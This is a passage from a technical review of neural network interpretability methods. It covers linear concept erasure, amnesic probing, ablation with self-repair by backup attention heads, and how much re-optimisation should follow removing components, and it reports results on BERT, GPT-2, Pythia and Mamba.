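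*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared mean projection with INLP for removing gender from word vectors. A single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the rest of the space less, as measured by how often the nearest neighbours of random words changed.

A property with k classes needs at most k − 1 directions. Parity has two classes, so one direction would be enough, but in Jiang's experiments INLP removed an average of at least 66 from each architecture. The extra directions may have carried other signals that the network uses.

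The same rule helps explain the results for language. Ten directions are enough to equalise the means of eleven languages, and Punglia and colleagues removed ten, but they estimated the directions on one set of problems and trained the probes on another. The refitted probes were still near-perfect, which implies that the language means in the second set differed outside the removed subspace. So the directions didn't transfer fully between datasets, but ten directions estimated on the second set might have equalised its means.

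### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested whether a network needs a property by erasing it with INLP and measuring the effect on the network's own task. They erased grammatical and other linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context.

One control removed the same number of random directions, because any large removal can hurt performance. The other gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If this restored performance, the erased property could account for the loss.

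In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
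| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The evidence is strongest for parts of speech. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The evidence is much weaker for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers, and random removal was nearly as destructive.

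Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but erasing them did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase boundaries show that a property can be decodable without being necessary for a task.

The result changed slightly when Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict. Erasing information about where phrases start and end now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. Erasing a property also affected some kinds of words more than others. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

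Restoring the labels is not a fully decisive test, because this control also refits the output layer. Some of the recovery may have come from signals that survived the erasure but that the old output layer wasn't using. Retraining the output layer without the labels would separate the effect of refitting from the effect of the labels.

### Erasure in Jiang's networks

Jiang used the same approach and measured the relative drop, which is the share of a network's above-chance accuracy lost after the removal. On Parity and S3, removing one direction caused relative drops of 0 to 4.9%. Removing all the directions found by INLP, up to a limit of 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, caused drops of 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. As a control, removing random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 3.9%.

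The contrast may be smaller than it appears from these figures. An appendix lists average single-direction drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on Parity, far above the range of 0 to 4.9%.

The erasure was also often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some seeds reached the limit of 100 directions before a refitted probe fell to chance. For the LSTM on Parity, a refitted probe could still decode the answer 86% of the time, but the trained weights could no longer use it, and the network lost 96.5% of its above-chance accuracy.

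Large drops are also less informative at the layers Jiang chose. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang erased the correct answer itself from the last layer, directly before the network's output. If no linear readout can recover the answer there, a linear output layer can hardly recover it either. The drop confirms that the answer passes through that layer, but this would be true of almost any network that solves the task.

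For the remaining combination, Mamba on Parity, the drop averaged 46% but varied greatly between seeds. In one seed, removing 23 directions lowered a refitted probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%), but the network's task accuracy didn't fall. The network may have used a nonlinear trace of the answer, for instance through normalisation before the output layer, but Jiang didn't test this.

On Dyck-2 the erased layers came earlier in the network, so the result was less predetermined, but the random controls were much more damaging. INLP reached the limit of 100 directions every time, and removing random subspaces of that size lowered performance by 31 to 64%. Jiang therefore also compared removals of 32 directions. At that size, erasure lowered performance by 83% for the transformer and by 56% and 67% for the two state-space models, while random removal lowered it by less than 4%. Random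 removal still lowered performance by 28% for the LSTM and 14% for the GRU, so the evidence for those two is weaker.

A property is harder to erase from a larger layer. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained models with 768 dimensions per layer and removed up to 256 directions, but only 4 of 16 networks fell to chance. On Parity, the average drops were 71% for Pythia-160M and 89% for Mamba-130M, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were removed. On Dyck-2, removing random subspaces was enough to cause a 42% drop for Pythia-160M.

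A random subspace of equal dimension controls for the number of directions removed, but not for how much the activations vary along them. Removing 32 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer removes a quarter of the variance on average. INLP may choose directions with much more variance, which may also carry other signals. For single directions, Jiang also tested removing random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's, and the relative drop never exceeded 0.4%. The subspace experiments need a similar control, matched for variance.

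### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear erasure can leave a property intact if the layer encodes it in a nonlinear combination of units, as in the XOR example. Suppose y and t are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One unit carries t and a second carries the product y·t. The mean activations are the same for both values of y, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can still recover y by multiplying the two units.

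The same example shows why the data used to check the erasure can matter. Among examples with t = +1, the second unit equals y, so even a linear probe can decode y. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be hidden in a dataset overall but detectable among the nurses, so in some experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly distinguishes guarding a property across a whole dataset from guarding it within each category of the task.

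A linear rule can still predict the class better than chance when the class means are equal. Suppose a unit is always 0 for class A, and for class B is −1 two-thirds of the time and +2 otherwise. Both means are 0, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from this unit. But predicting class B whenever the unit is below −0.5 is right 83% of the time if the classes are equally common. LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other.

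An edit that depends on the correct label is even harder to interpret. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, then removed from each sentence's activation its component along the average for its own sequence. The best accuracy of a linear classifier of these sequences fell from 85% to 10%, but only to 81% when the averages were for the wrong sequences. The averages clearly captured much of the syntax. But every edited activation is exactly perpendicular to the average for its own sequence, and a nonlinear probe could use this to identify the sequence.

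Later layers can also make a property linearly decodable again. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the word was unmasked, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than without the erasure. To prevent this, *LEACE* introduces *concept scrubbing*, which applies the erasure at every layer in turn. Scrubbing tests whether the network needs the property in linear form anywhere, so it can't identify which layer uses it.

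### The most readable layer and the most fragile layer

In BERT, probe accuracy would have been a misleading guide to which layers use part of speech, though researchers often use it to find the layer that uses a property. With the target word hidden, probes decoded coarse parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but erasing the property hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and again at layer 12.

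Jiang found a similar mismatch on Dyck-2 by removing a single probe direction at each layer of the pretrained models. Layers are numbered from 0, and the ± figures are standard deviations over four seeds.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Relative drop at that layer | Layer with the largest drop | Largest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30 ± 19% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21 ± 23% |
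| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46 ± 20% |

The exact layers are uncertain because the drops vary a lot between seeds. For Pythia-160M, probes were also near-perfect from about layer 6 onwards, so which layer is best depends on tiny differences in accuracy. The mismatch didn't appear on Parity. On that task, Pythia-160M had its best probe and largest drop at the same layer, and no layer of Mamba-130M had a drop clearly above the random control.

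Redundancy could explain the mismatch on Dyck-2. If later layers contain a larger number of noisy copies of the answer, a probe can average them and become more accurate, while each direction matters less to the network. Testing this would require comparing how many directions must be removed to erase the answer completely at each layer. Jiang couldn't make this comparison, because removing even 256 directions didn't bring the Dyck-2 probes down to chance.

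## What does ablation measure when later layers compensate?

Ablation measures the combined effect on the loss of removing a component and of the changes this causes in later components. Even with the weights frozen, every later component receives a different input and computes a different output. When those changes push the prediction back towards the original, the measured drop in performance understates what the ablated component was contributing.

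The formulas for linear readouts don't account for compensation by later layers, because the units in a linear readout feed directly into the prediction. In a transformer, a component affects the prediction both by adding to the final sum in the residual stream and by changing the inputs of later components.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a *logit*. When a task has one right and one wrong answer, researchers usually track the *margin*, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A linear map turns the final sum into logits, so each component's own addition to the sum contributes a specific number of logits to the margin. That number is the component's *direct effect*.

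The *total effect* is how far the margin falls when a researcher ablates the component and every later component recomputes its output. The frozen drop is a total effect. If a component has a direct effect of 3 logits and ablating it lowers the margin by only 2, later components have made up for 1 logit, and this difference is called *self-repair*.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object task

The best-known example comes from indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small must end a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit for this task in 2022. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice and pass this information to the end of the sentence. There, three *name-mover* heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output.

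*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a combined direct effect of 2.52 logits for these three heads, about as large as the margin of 2.57. Yet ablating them lowered the margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads, the *backup name movers*, took over much of the copying, and their direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single-head drops | Drop when ablated together |
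|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group has a large frozen drop on its own. Ablating both together removes half the margin, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single-head drops. For random groups of the same size, the joint drop roughly equals the sum. Copies in a linear readout also have a joint drop larger than the sum, but their activations stay the same after a removal, whereas the backup heads change their output.

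In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called it the Hydra effect. The same year, McDougall and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of whichever token the model is about to predict. If earlier heads stop promoting a token, this *copy-suppression* head stops suppressing it, which offsets part of the drop in the token's logit.

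Rushing and Nanda carried out the most systematic study of self-repair in 2024. They attributed it partly to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and partly to a few late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu dispute that conclusion in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026). Gong and colleagues look for the components responsible for self-repair without making assumptions about the mechanism.

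### Conditional co-ablation

A backup may have almost no effect while the primary heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a primary set S that the researcher has chosen. The score of a candidate u is the growth in its effect:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact

Here an effect is the list of changes in the logits of all tokens. Its size is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. This variance is then averaged over prompts. For small changes, half the variance approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change. Computing the size requires neither gradients nor the right answer.

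To show why the second ablation is necessary, Gong and colleagues construct a network with the logits

z = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

where w is a pattern of logits that favors the right answer. The value q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. The backup's activation b is 1 unless ablated. An irrelevant unit n also has an activation of 1, but doesn't appear in the formula.

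With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b changes nothing. Ablating n changes nothing either. The two units have the same activation, and the slope of the output with respect to each is zero. Any score based only on ablation effect, activation and slope is therefore the same for b and n. With q = 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

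A second proof relates the score to *interactions*. The interaction between two units is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. For a larger set, it is the joint effect minus the separate effects and the interactions of all smaller subsets. Gong and colleagues prove that a candidate's effect after the removal of S equals its effect in the intact model plus every interaction that links it to members of S.

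Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer. Ablating one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Only ablating all three shows that they are redundant, and the whole effect is a three-way interaction. Conditional co-ablation finds the third head by removing the other two together, while adding up pairwise interactions would miss it.

### How well the method finds backups

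Gong and colleagues tested the method on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not primary name movers. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
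| Correlation of output size with the primary heads | Intact | 0.93 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Primary heads removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in pairwise interactions only | Both | 0.927 |
| Growth in the ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | Both | 0.984 |

The growth score identifies backup heads clearly better than the effect in either state alone. But correlating each head's output size with that of the primary heads, without ablating anything, does almost as well. These particular backups could therefore be recognised in the intact model by comparing them with the primary heads. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that examine one unit in isolation.

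Recovery depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the predictions. When these were used as the primary set instead, ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. The method's success therefore depended on something specific to the name movers, not only on the size of the disturbance.

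The top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, but the other four heads in the top eight may also take part in the repair. To test this, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze sets of heads at their original outputs so they could not respond. Freezing the top eight lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

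They then tested whether adding the selected heads makes a circuit a better model of the full network. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how much removing the name movers changes the circuit's margin and how much it changes the full network's. Adding the top eight heads reduced this difference from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The documented circuit scored 0.30. Selecting heads by their effect after removal gave the lowest score, 0.18, although this method was much worse at identifying the backups. A circuit can therefore match the size of the network's response without containing the heads that produce it.

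Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the score with the repair lost by freezing each head, in twelve tests covering four types of primary head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven, but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the selected heads together with the main heads for continuing repeated sequences did more damage than ablating random heads together with those main heads. The best gradient-based score from the intact model did about as well on average, so the advantage of conditioning the score on a removal may depend on how dormant the backups are.

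### Ablation as a dose

Gong and colleagues compare a model with and without a component. Ahmad and colleagues treat removal as one point on a continuous scale. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the *core*, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

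Let a be the core's activation on a statement and m the midpoint between its activations on the two statements of the pair. If a researcher sets the activation to v, the *dose* is

λ = (v − m)/(a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, a dose of 0 makes it the same for both statements, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

On this scale, a single replacement value can have opposite effects on different statements. Suppose the core's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2.5. Setting the core to zero gives the true statement a dose of −1.67, which is beyond a full reversal. The false statement gets a dose of +1.67, which makes its signal stronger than the original. Replacing the activation with 2.5 would be neutral for this pair, but it would give doses of −2.5 and +2.5 for a pair with activations of 3.2 and 2.8.

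Ahmad and colleagues next measured how a later component's contribution changes with the dose. At each dose, they replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded the margin lost. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, `own`, is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal about the verdict. The slope, γ, measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a *counterweight*, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A *relay* has a positive slope, so it contributes less as the signal weakens.

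The researchers tested 81 later directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not apply to the rest of the network, because the researchers had selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. A nonzero slope doesn't prove that the relationship is linear, but lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The response levelled off beyond −1.

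In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the indirect-object circuit followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the later components were already opposing the core before the ablation, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than switching anything on.

### Backup or released opposition?

Both accounts agree that a component's importance depends on what the rest of the network does. Ablation changes no weights, so under both accounts the capacity to respond must exist beforehand. The accounts disagree about what a compensating component contributes in the intact model, and whether it takes over any of the primary component's function after the ablation.

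Many common measurements can't distinguish the two. In the following example, a primary head has a direct effect of 3 logits, and one later component provides 1 logit of self-repair. The middle three columns give the later component's contribution to the margin.

| Type of later component | Primary intact | Primary at half strength | Primary ablated | Extra drop from ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
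| Released opposition | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded backup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Switched backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In all three cases, ablating the primary head lowers the margin by 2 logits, and then freezing the later component at its original output lowers it by 1 more. The interaction is also the same, because the joint drop always exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 1. With released opposition, the separate drops are 2 and −1 and the joint drop is 2. With either kind of backup, the separate drops are 2 and 0 and the joint drop is 3.

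A straight line doesn't distinguish released opposition from a graded backup either, because the two have the same slope and differ only in the intercept. The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof would follow a line if q fell gradually from 1 to 0, and its negative slope would class it as a counterweight. A backup differs in its contribution once the primary signal is gone. Conditional co-ablation is sensitive to this difference, since a component that only stops opposing has a smaller effect after the primary signal is removed and gets a negative score.

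Existing measurements on GPT-2 small support part of each account. Gong and colleagues weakened the primary name movers in steps of a quarter. With each step, the average drop from ablating one documented backup rose, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, and show no threshold at which the backups switch on.

But the backups already supported the answer in the intact model, where their direct effect was positive. Ablating them after the primary heads caused a further loss of 1.02 logits. If they had compensated only by ceasing to oppose the answer, this second ablation would have caused no loss. They are better described as partly active backups whose contribution grows as the primary signal weakens.

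The documented backups also account for only about half of the repair by attention heads. The backups' direct effect rose by 1.11 logits, and the other 133 heads' direct effect rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Part of the second increase seems to come from heads lowering the margin less, since the 133 heads lowered it on balance before the ablation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two kinds of repair in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. To get the total effect, they subtracted three terms from the direct effect of the ablated heads: released copy suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. After they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name, self-repair restored 0.97 logits. Released copy suppression accounted for 0.32 and other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation.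 Some of the 0.51 may not be backup activity, because the other components could include some that had been opposing the answer but weren't classed as copy-suppression heads.

For the true–false task, released opposition better explains at least some components. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the intact model, summed over the two statements, and +1.1 at a dose of −1. A straight line between these values passes through −0.5 at a dose of 0, where the core carried no signal. So most of the neuron's opposition was gone by that point, but it contributed toward the right answer only after the core's signal pointed to the wrong one.

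A direct test would measure the eight documented backups on the dose scale and report each one's contribution at λ = 0. A value near zero would support released opposition, and a clearly positive one would support a backup role. The test should use the neutral midpoint because zero ablation might overshoot it, which could make a counterweight look like a backup. Extra doses close to 0 would help detect a late switch.

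### How much of the repair is normalisation?

The two accounts also give different estimates for normalisation. Before each attention step, each MLP and the final linear map, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a component with a large output can shrink the stream, and dividing by a smaller number makes every remaining signal larger. The margin may then partly recover even though no other component has changed its behavior.

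Gong and colleagues reran their ablations in GPT-2 small with every normalisation divisor fixed at its original value. The documented backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling explained about a fifth of it. Normalisation had also been making irrelevant heads look more like backups. With the divisors fixed, average growth for these other heads fell from about zero to below zero, and ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

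Ahmad and colleagues put the share at no more than 4.5%. They argue that the final division multiplies every direct contribution by the same positive number, so it cannot turn opposition into support, which is the change seen with the Gemma neuron. At a dose of −1, this factor was between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models they checked.

These figures don't necessarily conflict. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in an activation from a similar statement, which may not shrink the stream. Gong and colleagues set three heads to zero, which is more likely to shrink it. They also fixed the normalisation throughout the network, whereas the 4.5% covers only the final step. Applying both ablations to the same heads, with the same normalisation divisors fixed, would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of ablation.

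### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair also makes frozen drops hard to compare between models. Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in six Pythia models trained on the same data and compared the models at a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly higher than before the ablation. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the margin fell by about 0.38 logits.

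One reason is that the smaller model had more suppression to remove. Its copy-suppression heads lowered the original margin by 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their original outputs to measure how much those heads' responses mattered.

| Model | Direct loss | Drop with all heads free to respond | Drop with backup heads held | Drop with backup and suppression heads held |
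|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair disappeared only when both the backup heads and the suppression heads were held fixed. Holding only the backup heads fixed had a larger effect in the two bigger models. With both kinds held fixed, the drop in these bigger models exceeded the direct loss, so the remaining responses of later components must have made the damage worse on balance instead of compensating for it.

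Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response at 12 billion parameters but only one at 1 billion, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models have fewer backups. They suggest that a response spread over many heads may include changes that partly cancel, but they didn't test this.

Compression can cause the same hidden damage. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54. They deliberately chose a poor compression method, so the exact numbers don't apply to normal use.

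### Joint ablation and refitting find different redundancy

Joint ablation can reveal redundancy that the network uses as it runs, while refitting a readout can reveal redundancy that it doesn't use. In the four-unit example, ablating a and b together caused the same drop as ablating a alone, and only refitting showed that b could replace a.

A dormant backup can produce the opposite result. Suppose a researcher records every head's output in the intact network, deletes the primary heads' columns from the data, and refits a readout on the rest. If the backup wrote nothing in the intact network, the new readout can't use it. The drop after refitting may then be large, even though the running network would have replaced the missing signal.

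In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) used both approaches on six transformers that predict labels for rows of a table. They first trained a separate copy of the model's output decoder for each layer. These decoders predicted well from early layers, while the original decoder needed later layers. The early layers therefore already contained much of the necessary information, but not in a form the original decoder could use.

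They then skipped one layer at a time and applied the same decoders to the layers that followed. Performance often dipped and then recovered when the skipped layer was in the middle or towards the end. In most of the models, it didn't recover after they skipped the first layer. The dip could mean that information was missing, or that it was present in a form unsuited to decoders trained on the intact network. Retraining the decoders after each skip would distinguish these explanations.

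The drop measured after refitting depends on whether the researcher records the activations before or after ablating the group. If they come from the intact network, the new readout can use only what the other components were already supplying. If the researcher ablates the group, runs the network again and then refits, the readout can also use whatever the later components supply in response.

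## How much of the network should be re-optimised after a removal?

To find out what information the remaining components already carry, a researcher should re-optimise only the weights after the removed group. Retraining earlier weights as well lets the network rebuild the missing signal, so recovered performance no longer shows that another component already carried it. Removing an input is an exception. Training cannot change the remaining inputs, so even retraining the whole network tests only what they can replace.

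### From frozen weights to full retraining

After removing a group, a researcher can change no weights, refit the readout, retrain all the layers after the group, or retrain the whole network. Each option adjusts all the weights that the previous one adjusts, and more. The smallest achievable drop in performance on the fitting data therefore shrinks or stays the same from one option to the next.

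For example, let u1 and u2 be independent inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be y = u1·u2. One unit in the first hidden layer computes p = |u1 + u2| − 1, which equals the target on every input. The second hidden layer passes on everything it receives, and a linear readout uses only p. The table gives the smallest achievable drop after a removal, assuming the network has spare units.

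| Removed | What remains | No weights changed | Readout refitted | Later layers retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit p | A unit with a copy of p | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unit p | Units that carry u1 and u2 separately | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unit p | Units that carry only u1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Input u1 | Input u2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input u1 | Input u2 and an unused copy of u1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

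In all three rows for unit p, full retraining brings the drop to zero, because both inputs are still available and another unit can learn to compute p. The same would happen for almost any hidden unit in a network with spare capacity. A zero drop after full retraining shows that the network can relearn the unit's function, but not that the unit was redundant.

Retraining only the later layers leaves the remaining first-layer activations unchanged, so the later layers act as a larger, nonlinear readout of them. If performance recovers, those activations must already have contained the information needed for the task, though perhaps in a form that a linear readout couldn't use.

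Every layer comes after the inputs, so the last two columns agree in the bottom two rows. Full retraining recovers the loss from removing an input only if another input carries the same information. For hidden units, the two columns can differ, and the difference is what the network has to relearn.

These are ideal values. Real training may stop before it finds the best weights, especially when it has many layers to adjust, so a failure to recover is weaker evidence than a recovery. Extra training can also improve an intact network, so a fair comparison gives it the same extra training.

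*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* tests the removal of units both with and without later fine-tuning. In a small digit classifier with all weights held fixed, ablating groups of units with high importance scores lowered accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than ablating groups with low scores. The pruning experiments deleted low-scoring units in several rounds and fine-tuned the network once at the end. The ablation provides the main evidence that the score identifies dispensable units, because fine-tuning could have rebuilt what the pruning removed.

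### Two opposite results from refitting the readout

Two studies from 2026 refitted only the readout after a removal. Performance mostly recovered in one and mostly didn't in the other.

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained their 4,096-unit networks on clustered synthetic data, where the target depends on a different input direction in each cluster. They selected the units that accounted for 99.9% of the total weight-based importance and tested them with the original readout. They then froze these units and refitted the readout's weights and intercept.

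Of the four kinds of unit used, ReLU and GELU units apply a fixed nonlinear function to one weighted sum of the inputs, while ReGLU and SwiGLU units multiply two weighted sums after applying such a function to one of them. The table lists the mean squared error on test data, averaged over three training runs. The important directions lie along the coordinate axes in the aligned data but not in the oblique data.

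| Data | Unit type | Units kept | Full network | Kept units, old readout | Kept units, refitted readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | ReLU | 3,879 | 0.0544 | 0.0851 | 0.0537 |
| Aligned | GELU | 431 | 0.0235 | 0.0297 | 0.0240 |
| Aligned | ReGLU | 406 | 0.0119 | 0.0119 | 0.0118 |
| Aligned | SwiGLU | 249 | 0.0051 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Oblique | ReLU | 3,332 | 0.0305 | 0.0305 | 0.0301 |
| Oblique | GELU | 502 | 0.0268 | 0.0357 | 0.0299 |
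| Oblique | ReGLU | 399 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 | 0.0106 |
| Oblique | SwiGLU | 692 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |

The removal noticeably hurt only three of the eight networks, and refitting repaired two of these almost completely. In the third, the GELU network on oblique data, refitting removed about 65% of the extra error. A gap also remained on the training data, so overfitting can't fully explain the remaining error. The deleted units may have carried something that the kept ones could not replace. But the researchers refitted the readout by gradient descent, so part of the gap could come from stopping training too early.

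Deleting about 5% of the units in the ReLU network on aligned data raised its error by more than half before refitting. Deleting a unit is equivalent to zero ablation, and ReLU activations are never negative, so the deletions may have shifted the network's average output. Refitting only the intercept, which is all that optimal ablation does in a linear readout, would show how much of the increase in error came from this shift.

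After refitting, this network also had a slightly lower error than the full network. The full network's original readout was therefore not quite the best one for its units, and refitting it too would give a fairer baseline. Abedsoltan and colleagues conclude that the kept units are approximately sufficient, not that each is necessary.

Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) found the opposite in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*. They added a side pathway modelled on the cerebellum to a recurrent network. At each step, this pathway receives the current input and the network's state and returns a signal that the network adds to its next update.

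The network trained on sequences of ones and zeros. In the matching task, it had to report whether the last bit matched the one N − 1 steps earlier. In the parity task, it had to report whether the number of ones among the last N bits was odd or even. N started at 2 and increased by one whenever accuracy passed 98%.

Silencing the pathway after training lowered accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points on matching and 45 on parity, which left parity accuracy close to chance (50%). Voce and colleagues then retrained only the readout. Matching accuracy partly recovered at larger N but stayed well below the intact network's, while parity accuracy hardly recovered and remained near chance for most N.

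This result rules out a mismatch between the old readout and the new activations as the only explanation. If the network's state had still contained the answer in linear form, a refitted linear readout could have used it. Separate linear decoders trained on the state after the ablation also performed poorly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.58 for matching at N = 12 and 0.67 for parity at N = 6 (chance is 0.5).

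The two studies differ in what the removal does to the remaining units. Abedsoltan and colleagues deleted units from a single hidden layer, where each unit computes its activation independently of the others. The kept activations therefore stayed the same, and only the readout no longer fit them. In the recurrent network, the missing signal changes the state at the first step, and the error carries into every later step, so refitting the readout cannot undo it.

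The answer may still have been present in a nonlinear form, which a linear readout would miss. Silencing the pathway also sets its signal to zero, and holding the signal at its average might have done less damage.

The trained network depended on the pathway, but the results don't show that the task requires it. Voce and colleagues also trained networks without the pathway, giving them more recurrent units to keep the total number of parameters about the same. These networks learned almost as much, reaching an average N of 31 on matching and 16 on parity, compared with 35 and 19 for networks with the pathway.

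### Refitting readouts on part of a pretrained layer

Earlier studies refitted readouts on subsets of a pretrained network's units to estimate how many were redundant. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied two language models, BERT and XLNet, each with 9,984 units across all layers. They grouped units with correlated activations, kept one unit at random from each group, and trained new classifiers on the units they kept. Average accuracy did not fall after they removed 85% of BERT's units or 92% of XLNet's.

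The kept units were not necessarily close substitutes for the deleted ones. At the cutoff that gave these figures, units could be grouped when their average correlation was only about 0.3, or 9% shared variance. More likely, the kept units together were enough for the tasks, or many of the deleted units were irrelevant to them.

Dalvi and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of units that preserved 97% of full performance on each task. Word-level tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, needed 280 to 750 units, while sentence-level tasks needed only 10 to 400. They counted irrelevant units as redundant, so the results show how few units are enough but don't show how many of the others duplicate information. For the sentence-level tasks, they had first fine-tuned the whole model, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few units. The very small sets may therefore reflect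 fine-tuning more than the original model.

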